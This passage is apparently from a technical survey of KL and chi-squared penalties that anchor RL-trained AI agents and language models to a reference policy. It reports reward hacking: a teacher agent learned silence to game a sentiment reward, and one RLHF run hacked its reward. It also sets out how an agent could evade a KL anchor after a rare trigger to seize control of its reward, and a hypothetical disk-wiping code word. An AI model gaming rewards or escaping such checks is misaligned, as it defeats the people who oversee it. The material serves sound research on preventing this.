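One bit is 0.69 nats. U is the agent's utility function, h is the history so far, ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to that history, and d is a constant. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies, which makes the stated bound looser but still valid.)

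The proof builds a rival for every model in the mixture:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with a value above v.
2. For each model of the person, write a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the actions of that high-value policy.
3. The second program is longer than the first by at most the number of bits in the formula. Call this Δ. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
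4. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
5. When E happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight belongs to models that predict the high-value policy. The imitator's probability for any course of action is at least 2^−Δ times the policy's own, so the total divergence is at most Δ bits.

The limit covers the agent's entire remaining lifetime, because the imitator adapts to what it observes. Suppose Δ is 20, so about one millionth of the weight is on the rival models, and the other models give each of the policy's actions a probability of 1%. The first four actions then add 4.6, 4.6, 3.9 and 0.7 nats to the KL divergence. By then nearly all the weight is on the rival models, and all later actions together add about 0.01 nats.

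The event must be simple, because its description adds to Δ. The behaviour must also be simple, and "do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction even if carrying it out is complicated. Separately from the theorem, Cohen and colleagues assume that such behaviour is harmful, because an agent could secure the highest possible reward by taking control of how people assign it.

More data about the person gives little protection. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, because more of them have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a time step with a short description, such as step one trillion, is itself an unprecedented event. A patient agent can copy the imitator until then and save its KL budget.

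### How much does the idealisation matter?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a language model is not a weighted list of programs. The bound is also loose. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, since it is only the length of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 500 bits of code would put the bound at 347 nats, far above the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their own experiment, so the theorem does not show that a tight budget would fail. The last term also adds to the bound and can grow as the history gets longer, though v can be chosen to keep it fairly small.

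The result is worth taking seriously because Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If even an ideal predictor leaves room for behaviour the person would never show, better prediction alone will not rule that behaviour out. Neural networks may favour short programs in a similar way, a conjecture the paper attributes to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A real network might rule out unfamiliar behaviour more firmly than the ideal predictor, or less firmly, so the question needs experiments.

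### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained with PPO wrote the teacher's. After each reply from the student, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral.

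A fixed penalty per token did not work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this prevented the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a hard KL budget into the policy:

1. The network chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token. At the start of training this is 1/16, or 0.625 nats of a fresh budget of 10.
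2. It also proposes changes to Mixtral's probabilities for the next token.
3. A search finds the mixture of the changed and original probabilities whose KL divergence from the original equals the chosen amount. If even the full change falls short of that amount, the policy uses the full change.
4. After the policy samples a token, the program subtracts that token's log-ratio from the budget.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many fit into one episode, and the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added little KL. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change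 the spacing or guarantee silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to make silence more likely and partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two teachers.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
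| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total budget. This halved the average divergence per token, but the teacher did not become more like Mixtral. Silent turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent will behave normally in a long conversation.

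Cohen and colleagues think the teacher was further from real people than from Mixtral. A pattern within 10 nats of the reference can be as rare there as one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. This is a guess, since text from the web may include blank templates and damaged transcripts, which they do not count.

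The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a predictive model into a simple pattern, and keep it there, with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test other parts of the theory, because the agent's silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and no unprecedented event triggered it. The evidence comes from three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned to earn much less reward.

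### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference rather than the KL divergence, which they consider safer than total variation distance. Their proposed reference is the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It also keeps many models of the person and weights them by how well they have predicted so far, but it does not average them. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

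Suppose there are four models of a person who manages files, and α is 0.05. The fourth model is outside the top set because its weight of 0.01 is below 0.05 × 1.00.

| | Weight | Archive | Compress | Delete without asking | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| Model C | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Model D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
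| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 0.624 | 0.348 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |

An agent anchored to the ordinary imitator with a budget of 1 nat could delete files without asking in 47% of cases. If it were anchored to the pessimistic imitator instead, no finite budget would allow it to delete files without asking.

The guarantee has two steps. If α is below δ times the weight that the true model of the person had at the start, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Since a lower reference probability can only raise the KL divergence:

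KL(agent‖person) ≤ KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator)

Any budget that holds for the imitator also holds for the person. If the person would never take some action, the agent won't either.

The agent must be free to choose no action, because there may be no complete policy within the budget. Ideally a person then decides. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that such requests become rare, by showing that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking has an expected value of at most:

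|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Here |A| is the number of actions and w is the starting weight of the true model. The limit is finite, but with four actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it is about 10²⁰, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone would use it in practice.

The imitator did much better in a small simulation, where it learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client request, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs. But the candidates included the true model by design, as the proofs require. Developers could not be sure of this for a real person, and they would also have to guess w to set α.

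The full method is intractable because nobody can keep track of every plausible model of a person. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues called finding a practical approximation an open question. One candidate is an ensemble, a set of separately trained models, with the imitator using the lowest probability that any of them gives an action. There is some precedent in 2019 work by Menda and colleagues, where an imitator that handed control back when its ensemble disagreed proved more robust. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. If every model gives a dangerous action the same small probability, taking the minimum doesn't make that action any less likely.

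Even a perfect version would limit what an agent could achieve, because behaviour much better than a person's may also be very different from it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an earlier design, a pessimistic agent that pursues reward itself and asks a mentor for help less and less often. The paper argues informally that such an agent should modestly outperform a human mentor.

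## Which measure of distance protects best?

Developers who anchor a policy must choose a formula for the distance and what to measure it over. In theory, the safest combination is chi-squared divergence over occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the policies visit. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments, chi-squared gave the best result in four. In two of the five, a penalty on actions alone achieved almost nothing, whichever divergence it used.

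### What each measure charges for a rare action

To compare the measures fairly, suppose each limit is just loose enough for an agent to go from doing something harmless half the time to always doing it. That takes a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 1 or a total variation distance of 0.5. The table shows how common a rare event could become under each limit.

| Chance under the reference | KL of 0.69 nats | Chi-squared of 1 | Total variation of 0.5 |
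|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 11% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 6.8% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If p is the event's probability under the reference, a chi-squared limit of C caps its new probability at:

q ≤ p + √(C p(1 − p))

The cap shrinks roughly with the square root of p, so an event a hundred times rarer has a cap about ten times lower. KL divergence depends on rarity only through a logarithm. When an action becomes a thousand times more common, it counts as 6.9 in the average that gives KL divergence and as 999 in the average that gives chi-squared.

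Total variation distance increases by the same amount for each unit of probability moved, wherever it goes. An optimiser therefore moves probability from the actions with the lowest reward to the single action with the highest. Suppose a trusted policy compresses files in 50% of cases, archives them in 30%, asks the user in 20% and never wipes the disk. The proxy reward is based on freed space and is 2, 3, 0 and 10 points for these actions. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the policy that maximises this reward asks in 10% of cases and wipes the disk in another 10%. Archiving stays at 30%, even though its reward is above the trusted policy's average.

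Cohen and colleagues prove in general that, under a total variation limit, an action can become more likely than it was under the base policy only if it is optimal for the reward. The theorem holds even when the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation. Designers use an anchor because they suspect that the highest rewards are false, but under this limit every change moves the policy toward those rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence safer because any finite limit on it rules out outcomes that are impossible under the base policy, as does any finite limit on chi-squared divergence.

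The objection matters less for trust regions, such as the total variation limits in DPPO, because they take the reward as given.

A chi-squared penalty also changes the trade-off in the earlier business-plan example, where a user asks for comments on a flawed plan. If the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy is:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × (1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β)

Here r̄ is the reference policy's average reward, and the formula holds as long as it gives no negative probabilities. An answer's probability increases in proportion to how far its reward exceeds r̄, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with reward.

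| | Reference | KL, β = 2 | Chi-squared, β = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Flattering answer | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both penalties hold the exploit to about 5%, but only the chi-squared penalty also removes the flattery. No KL coefficient could raise the probability of the sound answer above 0.76. Chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes making rare answers more likely, but penalizes changes to common ones fairly lightly. This suits the example because the flattery, which training should remove, is common and the exploit is rare.

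### Similar actions, different states

In one environment that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, a policy controls the insulin dose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The base policy imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers.

A policy trained on the proxy learned to give slightly less insulin. Each dose was close to what the base policy would have given, so a penalty on actions stayed small. But the effects added up, and the patient's glucose typically ended far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions only compares the doses the two policies would give in the states the trained policy reaches, so it doesn't penalize reaching a glucose level that the base policy would have avoided. A penalty on the occupancy measure does, because it compares how often each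 glucose level occurs under each policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment. This holds for KL, chi-squared and every other divergence of the same family, with any scaling. In their counterexample, an agent can move from a good state to a bad one but not back. In the good state, the base policy makes this move in 1% of steps and the new policy in 2%, a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from 50% to 67%. The proxy rewards the bad state, so the penalised objective goes up while the true reward goes down.

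The proof fixes the penalty first, then uses an environment with a horizon long enough for that penalty to fail. A developer who knew the horizon could strengthen the action penalty in advance, but the stronger penalty would also restrict harmless changes in dose.

### A lower bound on the true reward

The case for chi-squared occupancy divergence rests on a formal version of the idea that a reasonable proxy tracks the true reward under the base policy. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. Let J(π) and J̃(π) be the averages of these rewards under a policy's occupancy measure, and let σ and σ̃ be their standard deviations under the base policy π_b. The proxy is r-correlated, for some r above 0, if:

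E[(R̃ − J̃(π_b))/σ̃ × (R − J(π_b))/σ] = r

where the average is over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A learned reward can meet this condition if it is accurate there. When its mean squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, for example, r is at least 0.8.

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues applies to any policy that never enters a state or takes an action that the base policy never does:

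(J(π) − J(π_b))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(J̃(π) − J̃(π_b))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²(μ_π‖μ_b))]

Here μ_π and μ_b are the two occupancy measures. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation and the chi-squared divergence is 1. The true reward must then have risen by at least:

(1/0.8) × (1 − √(0.36 × 1)) = 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 standard deviations

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, the error has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a quantity's average can differ between two distributions by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

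The same inequality also caps the proxy gain at √χ², so the 0.5 in the example is the best case. If the proxy had risen by 0.6 standard deviations, the guaranteed gain would be zero, and at 0.4 the bound would allow a loss of 0.25. The cap on the proxy gain holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite. The next table keeps the chi-squared divergence at 1.

| Correlation r | Proxy gain needed for any guarantee | Largest guaranteed true gain |
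|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

With a weak proxy, the policy has to achieve nearly the largest proxy gain possible at its distance before the theorem guarantees anything.

The bound leads directly to a training objective:

J̃(π) − λ√χ²(μ_π‖μ_b), with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

The base policy has a bound of exactly zero, so a policy that maximises the objective cannot earn less true reward than the base policy, but it might not earn more. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which a better policy exists but no policy has a bound above zero.

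### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two measures with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the policies apart. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions.
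2. Train the discriminator to predict which policy produced each record. With perfect training, its output d equals ln(μ_π/μ_b).
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's records.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (exp(d) − 1) from the proxy reward of each record.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

With λ = 0.1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a state-action pair loses 0.1 points if it has become twice as common as under the base policy, and 1 point if it has become 11 times as common. For a KL penalty, step 4 subtracts λd instead.

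### Results in five environments

The glucose simulator was one of five tests. Another simulated the autonomous cars described earlier, whose proxy reward was average speed. An agent with no anchor learned to park on a motorway on-ramp, which let cars on the main road drive fast while those behind it waited forever. In a pandemic simulator, the agent set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out the political damage they caused. In the RLHF test, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model learned from the scores of a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looked watered.

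The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
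| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

Measuring occupancy had the clearest benefit in glucose control. Neither action penalty beat the base policy, while the best occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the agent with a KL penalty on actions scored 0.06 points above the base policy, about as much as results varied between runs. Occupancy penalties did better but closed at most 21% of the gap. In traffic, a KL penalty on actions captured most of the available gain.

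In RLHF the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is small, and the two penalties differed more in reliability. The standard deviation across runs was 0.07 with chi-squared and 0.27 with KL. When a separate judge, GPT-4o mini, compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. However, one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking, and its win rate was only 11.9%. Chi-squared was also easier to tune. It beat the base policy at all five coefficients tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

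However, the KL penalty in this experiment differed from the usual one, which is reverse KL in the reward. Tang and Munos showed that the k3 estimator has the average gradient of forward KL when it is put in the loss. Laidlaw and colleagues used it this way, and their chi-squared loss adds the gradient of half the chi-squared divergence to the same forward KL gradient. The experiment therefore suggests that adding chi-squared to forward KL helps, but it doesn't show how chi-squared compares with reverse KL in the reward.

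All the figures in the table also depend on coefficients that Laidlaw and colleagues selected by the true reward each one produced, which developers could not do in practice. In the traffic task, the best coefficient for the strongest method was 0.00004. At a quarter of that value, the agent hacked its reward almost as badly as with no anchor.

### What the stricter measure costs

According to the theorem, developers could avoid this tuning by setting λ = σ̃, which is large enough for any positive correlation. But with that setting in the glucose control experiment, chi-squared regularisation over states and actions scored −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. The theorem guarantees that an exact solution does no worse than the base policy, but this guarantee does not extend to the practical algorithm. The shortfall presumably came from the discriminator or from imperfect training.

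Chi-squared divergence is hardest to estimate for the rare states where it should help most. The batches contained between 3,000 and 100,000 steps, so a state that the base policy visits once in a million steps would usually be missing from its records. The discriminator would then have no direct evidence of whether the state was rare or impossible under the base policy. The researchers also clipped the penalty on each step and left out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimated the divergence. Without clipping, training failed with numerical errors. But clipping limits the penalty for the large ratios that make chi-squared strict, so the algorithm does not enforce the 0.1% cap on the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

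The correlation is another weak point, because measuring it requires the true reward. Developers could ask people to rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but a sample can miss a rare disaster. Suppose the ratings show a correlation of 0.8, but they miss an event that occurs once in a million steps, has a true reward 1,000 standard deviations below average and doesn't affect the proxy. That event doubles the variance of the true reward and lowers the real correlation to 0.57. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the proxy gain needed for any guarantee rises from 0.60 to 0.82 without the developers knowing.

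Limiting chi-squared divergence also holds back useful new behavior. If the reference model finds a correct method of solving a problem once in a million attempts, the trained model can learn to use it in 10% of answers, but its reward has to exceed that of other answers by about 11.6β under a KL penalty and about 100,000β under the chi-squared penalty in the business-plan example. Best-of-n sampling has a chi-squared divergence from the original model of n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if no two answers tie, so a limit of 1 would allow developers to pick the best of three answers but not the best of four. Picking the best of 1,000 gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 500.

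### Chi-squared in preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also arrive at the chi-squared divergence (χ²), but by studying training on a fixed set of human preferences. The reward model may be wrong there because the data contain too few examples of some answers. If its typical error on the reference's answers is ε, its average error on another policy's answers is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). A chi-squared penalty therefore grows as the reward becomes more uncertain.

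Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO, replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). This corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. The KL term is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, as it did with flattery in the business-plan example, and DPO's method of recovering rewards from probabilities then fails.

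If rewards lie within a range R, the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 4 and β = 0.5, this limit is a factor of 9, compared with 2,981 under KL alone.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. With 100 comparisons in the data, the reference gives a safe answer, worth 0.5 points, 50% of the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1 point, 0.5% of the time, and a bad answer, worth 0 points, equally often. The remaining 49% of the time, it gives a fourth answer, also worth 0 points. There is a 13% chance that neither the excellent answer nor the bad one appears in the data, in which case the reward model may confuse the two.

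| Policy | Bad answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL, β = 0.22 (about the best) | 8% | 0.42 |
| Mixed penalty, β = 0.1 | 3% | 0.47 |

Switching to the mixed penalty helps much more when β is badly chosen than when it is well chosen. Huang and colleagues prove that its advantage also grows with the amount of data, because the best KL policy improves more slowly.

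The main theorem for χPO guarantees that it competes with every policy the data cover well, meaning every policy with a low chi-squared divergence from the reference. DPO's error can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. But the bound on χPO's error contains a factor of exp(2R). With R = 4, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 points of a well-covered policy would take more than 50 billion comparisons, even before counting the factor for the number of possible policies. The theorem therefore supports the method's design more than any particular setting, as with TRPO and SPIBB.

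### Language models that act over many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a chatbot that writes a single answer, the KL divergence over actions equals the KL divergence over occupancy. This holds even when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The researchers expect the two divergences to differ as developers train language models on multi-turn conversations and tool use.

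Whether the KL divergence between occupancy measures differs from the one between action distributions will depend on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including every tool's output, only one history leads to each state, so the environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio and the two divergences remain equal. They could differ only if developers described states by features that different transcripts can share, such as which files remain on a disk. The glucose simulator similarly compares blood sugar levels rather than histories of doses.

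The choice of divergence matters even with full transcripts. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher, a budget of 10 nats was enough to make a one-in-22,000 pattern common. A chi-squared limit of 1 would have held any pattern that rare to 0.7% of conversations, including a pattern of excellent teaching.

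## When does the anchor preserve behaviour one wants to remove?

A KL penalty preserves a fault when the reference model shows it often and the reward for dropping it is small compared with β. Other faults survive for reasons unrelated to the penalty, because the reward does not detect them or they almost never come up in training. There is little direct evidence about the penalty's effect. In one experiment with a small model, a coefficient ten times larger preserved a style of answer that training otherwise eliminated, but that style was harmless.

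### How much of a fault survives

In the closed-form solution for KL-penalised training, the optimal policy's odds of giving a bad answer over a good one are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the good answer's reward minus the bad one's and β is the weight on the KL penalty. This factor is above zero for any finite Δ, so the bad answer becomes rarer but never disappears.

Suppose a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right 20% of the time, so its odds of being right are 1 to 4. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies these odds by 2.7 and is right 40% of the time. At β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the policy is right 65% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the policy is right over 99.9% of the time. The next table shows how many wrong answers remain for other references.

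| Wrong answers in the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| 20% | 8% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 60% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 0.4% |

Each percentage point of wrong answers removed adds 0.01 points to the average reward, but the marginal KL penalty grows without limit as the share of wrong answers approaches zero. To cut that share from 80% to 1%, the reward gap must be about 6β. Each further tenfold cut requires the gap to be about 2.3β larger.

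These figures are for reverse KL. GRPO's usual penalty, k3 in the loss, has the average gradient of forward KL, for which *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a separate formula. If the reference is right in a share q of cases, the optimal policy is right in a share:

Z = (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq))/2

With q = 0.2, this gives 45% correct answers at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and 92% at β = 0.1. When β is small, the share of wrong answers falls only in proportion to β. At β = 0.1, 8% of answers are still wrong, compared with 0.02% under reverse KL.

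Both formulas describe the optimum, and a penalty can preserve more errors before training reaches it. In the LeetCode experiment, where runs stopped well short of the optimum, a coefficient of only 0.05 removed most of the gain in accuracy.

### Three reasons for survival

The first reason is that the fault is common in the reference, and in that case the anchor is responsible. Without a penalty, the optimal policy correctly answers every problem that it can. In practice, a common fault may still survive unpenalised training because, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note, developers rarely train models to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that, as long as something restrains the policy from moving away from the reference, it may not matter much whether the restraint is explicit or implicit. The paper offered this as a conjecture about why different training methods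 gave similar results, and did not test it on unwanted behaviour.

A fault can also survive because the reward barely distinguishes it from good behaviour. Suppose 20% of a reference model's programs work, and 30% of the working ones have a security hole that the tests do not detect. Every working program earns 1 point, so the optimal policy leaves the hole in 30% of working programs at every β. As training makes nearly all programs work, the share of all programs that work but are insecure rises from 6% to almost 30%. Dropping the penalty would not solve this, since the tests would still reward secure and insecure code equally, and the insecure share of working programs could drift in either direction.

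Between these two cases, the fault lowers the reward only slightly. If a secure program earned 0.1 points more than an insecure one, the insecure share of working programs would fall only from 30% to 26% under a penalty with β = 0.5. Without a penalty, insecure programs would disappear at the optimum, but training might take a long time to remove them because the difference in reward is so small.

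Finally, a fault can survive because training seldom reaches the situation where it appears. Suppose the file-managing agent wipes the disk whenever a prompt contains a certain code word, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A run with 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never including it. Developers compute both the reward and the penalty on training prompts, so if the code word never appears, the agent's response to it changes only as a side effect of updates on other prompts. SPIBB, by contrast, is designed to copy the baseline where records are scarce.

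| Why the fault survives | With a KL penalty | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the reference | Remains if β is large compared with the reward gap | Absent at the optimum, but may outlast a short run |
| Reward does not detect it | Keeps its share among equally rewarded answers | May become more or less common |
| Training seldom reaches it | Changes only through side effects | Changes only through side effects |

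### Anchoring only the right answers

An ordinary KL penalty holds the model to the reference's mistakes as well as its skills. The method in the 2026 paper, correctness-conditioned KL regularization (CoKL), tries to separate the two. It starts by splitting the forward KL divergence into three parts:

KL(π_ref‖π) = kl(q, Z) + q × KL(right answers) + (1 − q) × KL(wrong answers)

The first part compares how often the two policies are right. The second compares how they divide their right answers among different solutions, and the third does the same for wrong answers.

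Take a mathematics problem that the reference solves by algebra in 15% of attempts and by geometry in 5%. After training, the model uses algebra in 79% of attempts and geometry in 1%, and its wrong answers keep their old proportions. The parts come to:

- how often the model is right: 0.83 nats
- division among right answers: 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.11 nats
- division among wrong answers: 0 nats

Nearly nine tenths of the penalty comes from the rise in accuracy, which is the purpose of training, and only about a tenth from the near loss of a valid method.

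CoKL keeps only the comparison among right answers. It would penalise this model by 0.54 nats, but the penalty would be zero if geometry still made up a quarter of the right answers. The objective is Z minus β times this penalty. Since Z cannot exceed 1 and the penalty cannot be negative, the best possible value is 1. A policy reaches it by never giving a wrong answer and dividing its right answers exactly as the reference does, which is equivalent to deleting the reference's wrong answers and rescaling the rest.

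Under an ordinary penalty, by contrast, the optimal policy is less than perfectly accurate whenever the reference is. The CoKL paper calls this shortfall the correctness gap and proves that it grows with β for both forward and reverse KL.

In training, CoKL works as follows:

1. The reference writes eight answers to each of a set of prompts, and a program checks them. Developers discard any prompt without a right answer.
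2. At each update, the algorithm raises the probability of the reference's right answers.
3. It also lowers the probability of the current model's own right answers. This offsets the overall push toward being right that step 2 would otherwise add, and leaves the task's reward to provide that push.
4. If none of the current model's eight answers is right, the algorithm skips step 3, so the update does push the model toward right answers.

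CoKL addresses only faults that the checker marks as wrong. An insecure program that passes the tests counts as right, so CoKL would keep the security hole in 30% of working programs. It also offers no protection on problems the reference never solved, where a model might find a way to cheat the checker.

### Tests of CoKL

The researchers first tested CoKL in a simulation with 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for each input. The reference chose a correct action about 10% of the time. They compared CoKL with forward KL, reverse KL and other penalties at coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.3, with five runs each. When they matched the methods at about 96% accuracy, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use and kept their relative probabilities closer to the reference's.

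This is direct evidence about the penalty, and the formulas may explain why the choice of divergence matters. Reaching 96% accuracy from a reference that is right 10% of the time requires a β of about 0.19 with reverse KL and about 0.045 with forward KL. A policy trained with an ordinary penalty can therefore reach high accuracy if the penalty is weak enough, but a weak penalty does less to preserve alternative solutions.

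The language-model tests instead measured performance in mathematics and chat. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, then on general chat, and applied the penalty only to mathematics prompts during the chat stage. The reference was the model at the end of the mathematics stage. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests, followed by the chat score from a reward model.

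| Method in the chat stage | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Reverse KL on all answers | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Forward KL on all answers | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

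CoKL preserved about as much mathematical skill as ordinary forward KL and allowed more progress in chat, by 6.9 points for the smallest model and 1 to 2 points for the others. Because the chat training was not meant to correct mathematical mistakes, the experiment shows how well each penalty prevents forgetting, but not whether an ordinary penalty preserves faults that training is meant to remove.

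The results for reverse KL are a poor measure of how well the method works, because the researchers chose its coefficient, 0.001, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model and kept it for the others. With this penalty, the largest model scored far lower in mathematics than it did with no penalty.

In a further test, the researchers added a term to CoKL that pushed the model toward the reference's right answers whenever the model's accuracy on the mathematics prompts fell below the reference's. The added term lowered the chat score at all three sizes and improved mathematics at only one. Tying the model to the reference's overall accuracy therefore reduced new learning somewhat without reliably preserving the old skill.

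### Answer formats planted in pretraining

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty and tracked a behaviour they had put into the starting model. They trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch on mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions. Two sets were written in code, each with its own recognisable format, and the third was in ordinary language. They then trained the model with PPO on school mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

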